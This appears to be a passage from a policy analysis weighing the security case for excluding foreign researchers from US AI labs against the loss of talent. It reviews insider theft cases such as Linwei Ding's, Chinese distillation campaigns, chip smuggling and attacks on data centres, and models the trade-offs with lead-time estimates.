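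Restrictions could have done the most damage to America's ability to attract researchers, but the evidence on this is also the weakest. The share of China's top AI researchers who work in the United States has fallen by more than 30 percentage points since 2019. Most of that drop probably reflects the growth of China's own AI industry, since few of the missing researchers went to third countries and the number in the United States kept growing. Visa rules may still have kept out a substantial minority. No published study has compared, for instance, Chinese students who got American visas with similar students who were refused, so any precise figure would be a guess.

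None of these estimates covers the H-1B fees, the limits on student stays or the June order against Anthropic. Those measures also affect people from India, Europe and elsewhere, about whom there is much less evidence. A student who turned down a place in an American doctoral program in September 2025 might not appear at NeurIPS as an established researcher until about 2030.

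## How AI secrets have been lost, and what staff screening could have stopped

The evidence on theft of AI secrets is patchier than the evidence on departures, because a researcher who moves to Beijing usually appears on conference papers within a few years, while one who copies files may never be noticed. Evidence of theft comes from court cases, companies' accusations, government warnings and a few leaks that were too public to hide. The United States can lose AI secrets or equipment through insiders, outside hackers, distillation, chip smuggling, accidental leaks and physical attacks on data centres. Whom a lab employs mainly affects the risk from insiders, and in the best-documented insider case a ban on foreign staff would probably not have excluded the thief.

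### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding moved from China to California at 23, earned a master's degree and worked for two chip design companies before Google hired him in 2019, according to The Wire China, which covered his trial. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he had authorised access to confidential documents about how the centres operated.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began on 21 May 2022 to copy material from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turn the notes into PDFs and upload them to a personal account. Within a year he had moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets among them. These were plans for the systems that train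 models, covering Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the indictment's seven categories of secrets was model weights.

Google already had many of the defences that people now recommend to AI labs. It limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, and had an alarm for employees whose badge and laptop appeared to be in different places. Ding got past them all with simple tricks. A Google security employee testified that copying and pasting had removed the labels that the monitoring software looked for. When Ding travelled to China, his intern swiped his badge at the office, and Google did not notice that his laptop was abroad.

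Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded another 66 files. Ding told an investigator on a video call that he had no plans to leave, and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case. About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a start-up, Zhisuan. Google searched his older activity only after this tip, and found the other uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

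In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the verdict as proof of theft for China's benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Ding's uploads had ended by spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "no indication" that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government.

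Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the Beijing start-up incubator that had invested in Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described Ding as convicted of espionage, but the judge had overturned that part of the verdict two months earlier.

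How much China gained is unclear. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secret files to anyone, although they alleged that he had shown the incubator a video of Google's technology as if it were his own. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. Ding may have been worth more to a Chinese employer for what he remembered than for the files. In August 2022 the chairman of a Beijing company that had offered him a job asked whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that "knowledge is not" once someone has left the job.

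### Would screening have caught him?

Reuters calls Ding a Chinese national. The Wire China reports that he was in the final stages of getting a green card about a year after joining Google, and that he could lose it because of his conviction. Neither the press reports nor the indictment gives the date he received it. If he had it by May 2022, when the thefts began, he was no longer a foreign person, so none of the deemed-export rule, the GATE Act's approach or an order like Lutnick's would have stopped him from reading the documents.

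A background check at hiring would probably have missed Ding too, because a Chinese recruiter first contacted him in August 2020, more than a year after he started at Google, and the thefts came later. Checks during his employment had a better chance of catching him. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there on behalf of the company that had offered him a job. Anyone who asked about his travel and outside work then might have found reason to check his uploads. The same checks would apply to an American engineer with an undisclosed start-up in the US.

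Google might have done even better with a simple technical rule that stopped laptops with access to chip designs from uploading files to personal accounts. Ding would then have needed a riskier method, such as photographing his screen thousands of times.

The case also weakens one argument for putting talent first, that a green card makes a researcher less of a security risk. Ding apparently had the right to stay permanently and owned a townhouse near San Francisco, but stole anyway because he wanted to found a company. But nothing in the evidence suggests that Chinese intelligence recruited him or threatened his relatives, the danger the Harrises emphasise.

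### Other insiders

Insiders also steal for American companies. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in January 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020, but Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

In August 2025, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, partly because it alleged little wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but let xAI revise it. Labs also have commercial reasons to accuse rivals of theft, so these claims need the same caution as a prosecutor's charges.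 Still, they show that a lab can lose secrets to a competitor in the same city, where nationality rules don't help.

Two recent convictions come from fields close to AI. California Insider reports that the engineer Chenguang Gong was sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets about missile detection, in a case that also involved Chinese talent programmes. The Justice Department described Gong as a dual US-Chinese citizen. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man working in Arizona admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served.

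The table adds the Saudi OpenAI employee whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 and who is so far only a suspect. It leaves out Levandowski and Li because their citizenship played no part in the cases against them.

| Insider | Reported status | Ban on citizens of the GATE Act's five countries | Ban on all foreign persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Chinese citizen, reportedly with a green card | Exempt, if he had the card by 2022 | Exempt, if he had the card by 2022 |
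| Gong | US and Chinese citizen | Exempt | Exempt |
| Israeli citizen in Arizona | Israeli citizen | Not covered | Covered, unless he had a green card |
| OpenAI employee (accused) | Saudi citizen | Not covered | Covered, unless he had a green card |

A ban modelled on the GATE Act might have stopped none of the four cases. A ban on all foreign persons might have stopped two, but it would also have removed every Canadian, Indian and British researcher without a green card. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often each rule would work, and only two were at companies that build frontier models. But they are a reason not to assume that the typical thief is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa.

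### Stolen weights, intrusions and accidents

People who put protection first most fear the theft of a leading closed model's weights. Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, discussed this danger before a congressional commission on 30 April 2026. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) lists weights among the things China might want to steal. But its account of how China has actually acquired American models describes the copying of their answers and gives no example of stolen weights.

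The best-known leaks of model weights happened after the developer had shared them with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its first LLaMA model, and within days someone had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its older models. Screening their own staff would not have prevented either leak, but both companies could have prevented them by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting outsiders use the models remotely.

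Outside hackers have reached at least one frontier lab's secrets. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had got into an internal OpenAI message board in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives thought the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the authorities. The breach is therefore little evidence of Chinese espionage, but a state agency could have used the same weakness.

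Lohn cites Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers stole intellectual property from American technology giants in 2009. He adds that many AI companies are young, have little experience being targeted by skilled spies, and depend on giving huge numbers of people access to their products. Poor basic security, such as default passwords and unencrypted data, caused most major past intrusions.

People can also gain unauthorised access to a restricted model without obtaining the model file. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a hacking-capable model then available only to selected organisations. This kind of incident differs from theft of the file because someone who can only type questions into a model loses access as soon as the company closes the account.

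On 31 March that year, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and blamed a packaging mistake. The release did not include the model's weights. Lohn noticed that it did include a routine meant to poison models built to copy Anthropic's product, so the company had revealed one of its defences to rivals. A vetted American employee can make a mistake like that as easily as anyone else.

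### Distillation by Chinese companies

Distillation is the best-documented route by volume. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the claims about each company.

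| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, used for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate Claude Code |
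| StepFun | Copying of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. If an American lab blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. In some prompts, they asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which could reveal steps the developer meant to hide.

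American labs had published some evidence of their own. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, payment and request data, and in some cases information from other firms. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI made similar accusations, and Lohn said Alphabet had too.

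A large campaign almost certainly took place, because several labs and three government agencies describe much the same behaviour and the account details are specific. However, the labs compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect their logs. There is weaker evidence that Beijing directed the campaigns, since the agencies said only that they ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". It is also hard to tell how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copied answers rather than from its developers' own work. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time.

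Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson was more direct, calling distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

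The Commerce Ministry disputed whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happened. Its comparison has a weakness, because Chinese developers release many of their models openly, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models to build competitors. Still, breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, and Lohn said it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage covered distillation. Senators had introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act two weeks before he testified, but he doubted it was strong enough to deter model theft.

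None of this required an employee inside an American lab. Even if a lab dismissed every foreign researcher, DeepSeek could still buy access through a reseller. An unreleased model is the exception, because only staff and a few testers can query it. The lab can limit and log how much each person does so.

Better detection works against outsiders, but it can harm customers. The agencies suggested that labs could secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know why.

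### Chips and data centres

Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. He cited a March 2026 case in which the Justice Department accused three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to divert servers to China. Such smuggling runs through sellers, false buyers and shipping companies, so AI labs' hiring rules hardly affect it. Lohn wanted more money for BIS, which tracks the shipments, and thought some system for checking where chips are would probably be worth its drawbacks.

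Attackers have also hit data centres. The clearest recent case was in March 2026, when drone strikes during the war with Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain, disrupting cloud services there. In 2021, a Texan named Seth Pendley received ten years in prison for planning to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. An undercover FBI agent had sold him fake explosives.

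Neither case involved data centre staff. The Gulf strikes confirm that data centres are vulnerable in wartime, which supports the Harrises' general concern, but they don't test the claim that someone could disable an American site for $20,000. Backup sites and air defence would have helped Amazon more than personnel checks. Screening contractors and guards makes more sense against a covert saboteur, who would need to get inside.

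### What China would want to steal

Past cases may be a poor guide if China's aims change, and Lohn thought they were changing. He said that until recently China had limited reasons to steal American AI. American companies were racing to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, while Chinese companies wanted their models to be widely used and offered free ones that were good enough for many jobs. China blocked American AI services at home and had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it. China may also fear that a foreign model contains hidden triggers or that the supplier will cut off access in a crisis.

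Models that are good at hacking gave China a stronger motive to steal AI secrets. Anthropic had kept Mythos off the market, so Chinese officials could not buy access to test it. Lohn concluded that theft was their only way to find out what it could do. Anthropic also held a list of thousands of unrepaired software flaws, which a hostile agency could use without the model.

Anthropic has since released a public model of the same class with safeguards, so part of this motive has weakened. It will return whenever a lab keeps a powerful model to itself. The list of flaws remains a motive, since a lab may have no good way to publish it before software makers have fixed them.

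Lohn argues that tacit knowledge may become easier to steal. A thief with the blueprints for an advanced chipmaking machine would still struggle to build one, and even more to keep it running, because engineers carry decades of experience in their heads. Companies are now writing down more of that experience so that AI agents can use it. A hacker may soon be able to copy knowledge that China could once get only by hiring the people who had it. That would make technical security more important and reduce the protection a lab gets just from keeping its staff.

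Lohn wanted specific federal cybersecurity requirements for AI companies large enough to afford them, and said Congress should demand proof that the companies can protect their technology before helping them with power, land or regulation. He also wanted visa programmes and a more welcoming climate to attract and keep foreign researchers, and did not propose removing them from the labs.

### Which remedies fit which routes

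The table compares four kinds of remedy. "Vetting everyone" includes checks after hiring, and "limits on customers" covers rules about who may buy chips, use a model or hold a copy of it.

| Route | Excluding foreign staff | Vetting everyone | Technical security | Limits on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Stops some; misses citizens and green card holders | Stops some, mostly through later checks | Strong for files, weak for memories | No effect |
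| Outside hackers | Little effect | Catches some inside helpers | Strongest remedy | Helps where partners hold copies or have access |
| Distillation | Matters only for unreleased models | Matters only for unreleased models | Detects and slows it | Strongest remedy, though resellers get round it |
| Chip smuggling | No effect at AI labs | Little effect at AI labs | Location checks may help | Strongest remedy |
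| Accidental leaks | No effect | Little effect | Catches many mistakes before release | Prevents leaks by partners |
| Physical attacks | Little effect | Catches some saboteurs on site | Strong against intruders, weak against missiles | No effect |

Excluding foreign staff has a clear benefit in only one row of the table, and even there a lab could use other measures that also cover Americans. People who favour exclusion could answer that counting rows is misleading. A single insider who understands a lab's best methods might do more damage than a million model answers collected for distillation, and a foreign intelligence service that could no longer recruit inside the lab would have to find a harder way in. This is a fair reply, particularly for algorithmic insights, which file monitoring can't fully protect. It supports limiting who knows the most valuable methods, but it supports choosing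 those people by nationality only if foreign researchers are much more likely to steal, which the court cases can't establish.

Measuring the difference in theft rates between foreign and American researchers would require knowing how many of each had similar access and how many of them stole something. Labs know how many had access but rarely publish the figures, and nobody knows how many stole something.

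### Thefts that nobody has found

Court records omit spies who are never caught. Google has some of the best security staff in the industry, yet it missed Ding's uploads for a year and a half and then learned of his start-up from a tip. Ding had promoted himself on stage in Beijing. Someone who took the same files and kept quiet might still be working at Google. Lyons's figure of thousands of incidents is a guess, but the true number must be higher than the court records imply.

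Some routes are also easier to detect than others. Distillation passes through a lab's own servers and leaves millions of records, whereas a private conversation leaves none. The large amount of evidence about distillation is therefore a poor reason to think that it does more harm than insiders do. Stolen weights can also be hard to detect, since a government that had copied a model might use it in secret for years. The Harrises could be right that China has taken far more than anyone has proved, but the absence of evidence doesn't support their claim.

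Prosecutors' choices also distort the record. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that agents were opening more than two counterintelligence investigations linked to China every day, according to California Insider. Nearly half of the counterintelligence investigations open at the time involved China. Investigators who look hardest at people with Chinese ties will find more thieves among them, even if other employees steal just as often. The weak cases that prosecutors brought under the China Initiative are another reason to doubt the record. When an engineer takes files to an American rival, the old employer is more likely to sue, so the theft may never enter the criminal statistics.

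Even when prosecutors prove a theft, we may learn little about who was behind it. Adams and Brown (2026) say in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof that someone meant to help a foreign government. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company it had accused of stealing an American method for making white pigment. Sidley observes in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result. So an acquittal on an espionage charge is weak evidence that no government was involved.

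Reports from companies could fill some of these gaps. Laws in California and New York already require large AI developers to report certain incidents, but Lohn called their requirements generic. He suggested that CISA might be able to use its existing powers to order AI companies to report breaches, much as another agency has issued security directives for pipelines and railways.

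## Which loss costs the United States more: people, know-how or models?

Stolen weights help a rival soonest, but a recruited researcher can stay useful the longest. Which loss hurts the United States most therefore depends on how large its lead is, how likely theft is, and how many researchers a lab would lose by trying to prevent theft.

### What each loss gives a rival

| What the rival gets | When it starts to help | Computing power needed | How long it stays valuable |
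|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Almost at once | Enough chips to run copies | Until the rival's own models catch up, though dangerous abilities last |
| Algorithmic insights | After the next training run | Enough to test the method and train a new model | Until the rival finds the method itself, someone publishes it, or a better one replaces it |
| A recruited researcher | After weeks or months | A share of the chips for experiments | Memories of the old employer's methods fade in value; skill lasts for years |

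Weights lose their commercial value fastest. A Chinese developer that is six months behind would probably have an equally good model of its own six months later, so the head start from stealing one shrinks every month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, timed tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need. It found that the length of task a model can finish half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best model can handle tasks nearly four times as long as the best model of seven months earlier.

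Methods hold their value longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a rival with seven-month-old methods would need about 1.8 times as much computing power as the leader, so stealing everything the leader knows would be worth roughly as much as an 80% larger data centre. The true gain is probably smaller, because researchers publish many of the improvements and the rival already has those. But the estimate covers only the years up to 2023, and methods may have improved faster since.

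China's shortage of chips affects these values. A Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A method that got nearly twice as much out of its remaining chips could make up for much of the loss. But Moonshot would still need some of those chips to test the method and train models with it, whereas stolen weights would let it skip the training. Tighter chip controls therefore increase the reward for stealing weights.

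Better defences against distillation also give Chinese companies more reason to want a model's weights, which are worth less to them while they can copy much of the model's ability by questioning it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). By late November the American labs' safeguards were having some effect. One person told Reuters, whose report The Business Times carried, that the safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model.

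A lab's working knowledge is hard to price, but Anthropic evidently thinks it is worth a lot. In the autumn it let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material was descriptions and data in a report. Many Anthropic researchers presumably know much of it already, and would still know it after changing jobs.

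### The size of the American lead

Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail American ones range from almost nothing to nine months. Lohn said in April 2026 that the Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and estimated that it was about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had rated the model more highly in its own technical report.

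Opinion shifted in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as "lagging by just a few months". Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) went further, saying the model had "all but erased" the lead. Its evidence was that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Front-end coding is only one skill, so this result is weaker evidence about the overall gap than CAISI's broader tests, though CAISI tested a different Chinese model.

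By November, forecasts had changed again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expected chip controls and the crackdown on distillation to leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap. Suppose the best American model scores 50 in January and 60 in May, and a Chinese model scores 55 in August. The Chinese model is seven months behind if measured from the January model, which it has beaten, and three months behind if measured from the May model, which it has yet to match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results. In this example, the American line reaches 55 in March, which makes the gap five months. But a smooth line can hide a sudden jump, and scaling01 acknowledges that this may be unfair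 to Kimi K3.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese AI scores at a record low of 6%, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how quickly American scores were rising.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so a thief who took a lab's stronger, unreleased model would gain more than the estimated gap. No one has published an estimate of how much more.

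### An illustration of the trade-off

Seven months, midway between Lohn's estimate and CAISI's, is a reasonable figure for what the United States could lose from one theft of a leading public model. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how likely such a theft is.

Imagine a rule that reduces the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points, for example from 30% to 20%. If each theft costs seven months of lead, the rule saves 0.7 months a year on average. Slower research also costs lead, and a lab that works 5.8% more slowly falls 0.7 months behind where it would have been after a year. The rule therefore breaks even at a slowdown of about 5.8%:

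break-even slowdown = cut in the yearly chance of theft × months lost per theft ÷ 12

Suppose 70% of researchers are foreign-born and the rule makes one in ten of them leave, so the lab loses 7% of its researchers. If research slows in proportion, the lab loses 0.84 months of progress a year, slightly more than the rule saves.

The result changes a lot with the inputs. The table gives the largest slowdown that would be worth accepting.

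| Lead lost per theft | Chance of theft falls by 5 points | By 10 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months ("a few months") | 1.3% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 6 months (Lohn) | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 8 months (CAISI) | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 9 months (Ahmed) | 3.8% | 7.5% | 15% |

The figures for researchers are better than those for thefts. The 70% comes from CSET's list of leading authors, many of whom are probably citizens or permanent residents by now, so a rule about foreign persons would not apply to them. The NeurIPS data are a better starting point for a rule that mainly affected researchers from China. In those data, about 40% of researchers at US institutions took their first degree in China. The study of 100 such researchers suggests an extra loss of about three in 100 over six years, and at most about 11.

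| Case | Researchers affected | Share of them lost | Slowdown, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Chinese-educated researchers, likely extra departures since 2019 | 40% | 3% | 1.2% |
| The same, at the upper end | 40% | 11% | 4.4% |
| A lasting ban that takes half of them off the work (assumed) | 40% | 50% | 20% |

If restrictions drove away only as many people as past ones seem to have, and each theft set the United States back seven months, a 10-point cut in the chance of theft would justify them. But past restrictions mostly affected visas and federal grants. A rule that kept researchers away from their own lab's models would be much harsher, and the 20% slowdown in the last row is larger than any figure in the first table.

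The 10-point cut in the yearly chance of theft may also be too generous. Suppose that chance is 20%, insiders account for half of it, and excluding foreign staff would stop half of the insiders, roughly what the few known cases suggest for a ban on all foreign persons. The chance would fall by five points, and the break-even slowdown would halve to 2.9%. The rule would then do more harm than good if departures reached the upper end of the past range.

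The security case for excluding foreign researchers depends on how much exclusion would lower the chance of theft. A high chance of theft doesn't necessarily strengthen that case, even if China is already inside the labs. If a foreign intelligence service can also get in through hackers, suppliers and American employees, excluding foreign researchers may hardly reduce its chance of success.

The same calculation strongly favours security measures that researchers barely notice. A control that cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth a slowdown of up to 0.6%, or about 15 minutes in a 40-hour week. An interface that lets people use a model without copying its weights could easily meet that standard.

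### What the calculation leaves out

In the formula, a theft permanently cuts the American lead by seven months. In practice, the rival's gain would shrink to zero over the next seven months as its own models caught up with the stolen one. A rule that prevented one such theft every ten years would therefore raise the average American lead over the decade by only about 0.2 months. By contrast, a lasting slowdown of 5.8% would take away 3.5 months of lead in five years. On these assumptions, keeping researchers matters far more than the formula suggests.

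The formula may understate the harm of theft relative to a slowdown, for two reasons. Part of a thief's gain lasts, because a stolen model can help to build its successors. A slowdown in America could also slow China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese progress into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and other routes. If a third of Chinese progress came from American work (an assumption, since they give no figure when making this distinction), a 5.8% slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than the formula implies, and the break-even point would rise to about 8.8%.

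Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes a broader, long-term case for talent. It argues that controls on technology can gain time but produce no scientific breakthroughs, and that lasting leadership goes to the country where the best engineers want to work. Its main evidence is the spread of freely downloadable Chinese models, which made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This is good evidence that the United States can't keep capable AI to itself, but it doesn't show how much a foreign researcher contributes. A few months' delay can still matter a great deal if it keeps a powerful hacking model from an opponent during a crisis.

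Some researchers also contribute much more than others. Suppose a tenth of a lab's staff produce half of its best ideas. If a fifth of that group leave, the lab loses 2% of its people but 10% of its best ideas. This worry is more than theoretical, since two of the ten researchers in the NeurIPS sample who returned to China were founders of start-ups. But some departures might have little effect on a lab that has plenty of people and too few chips. If research output rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, losing 7% of them would reduce it by 3.6% rather than 7%.

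The loss also depends on where people go. The United States loses an engineer's work whether the engineer leaves for a university in Toronto or for Moonshot, but an engineer who joins Moonshot also speeds up a rival and may bring it the methods that the rule was supposed to protect. Researchers who never come are harder to count, but their absence adds up. If a rule kept out recruits equal to 2% of the workforce every year, the shortfall would pass 5.8% in the third year, even if no one already at a lab resigned.

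Misuse is the biggest omission on the other side, since months of lead don't measure the harm done with a stolen model. Axios cites an April warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, not years. A government that thought misuse was as bad as losing another five months of lead would count a theft as a loss of twelve months and accept a 10% slowdown for the same 10-point cut.

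How heavily misuse should count depends on what attackers could do without stealing anything. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models, using Anthropic's technology, to attack real victims with ordinary hacking tools. That attacker needed access to the models but not their weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want society to become more resilient rather than rely on stopping their spread. If they are right, a theft mostly makes a danger arrive some months sooner, though defenders may need those months to repair software.

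### When models do the research

So far the calculation treats a stolen model only as a product. A model that can do AI research is also a source of labour, and a thief with enough chips can run many copies at once.

METR's study of Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), suggests that this change is well under way. Since October 2025 the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would stop it. Mowshowitz extrapolates that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI automates the research that makes it better, could arrive in 2027. That claim is more speculative than the doubling.

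Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. This supports the view that unreleased models are the most valuable to steal, because they would bring a rival closer to the lab's actual pace of research.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a newer model helps a researcher. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. A rival whose best model was as good as Opus 4.6 might get a similar boost by stealing Fable 5, at least on tasks like this one. But this was a small pilot with a single task, where success was easy to measure, and choosing what to research is harder to speed up and to test.

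A faster pace of research doesn't by itself change the break-even point, because the formula counts both losses in months. If research everywhere went twice as fast, seven months of lead would represent twice as much progress, but so would the months a lab lost to a slowdown. The break-even point does change if a thief uses the stolen model to speed up its own research. If the model made a rival's research 50% faster for six months, the rival would gain three months on top of the initial seven. The loss from a theft would then be ten months, and a 10-point cut in its likelihood would be worth a slowdown of 8.3%.

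A thief would need a lot of computing power to benefit from a stolen model that can do research. Chinese labs are short of chips for training their own models, and any chips they used to run the stolen one would be unavailable for other work. Chip controls therefore limit the damage from a theft, even though they make theft more tempting. American data centres also become more valuable when models do research, because a lab that lost one would lose part of its capacity for research.

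If AI could replace researchers, protecting models and infrastructure would clearly be a higher priority than retaining talent. But automation might instead make researchers more valuable. When one person can direct many AI agents, losing that person means losing more research than before, provided the agents can't choose good projects on their own.

METR's November findings suggest that, for now, models often can't replace people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that public models could finish tasks that take people up to 27 hours, as long as the answers were easy to check, but did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

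Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs have trained their models hardest. Epoch warned that progress might not have sped up as much on other kinds of work.

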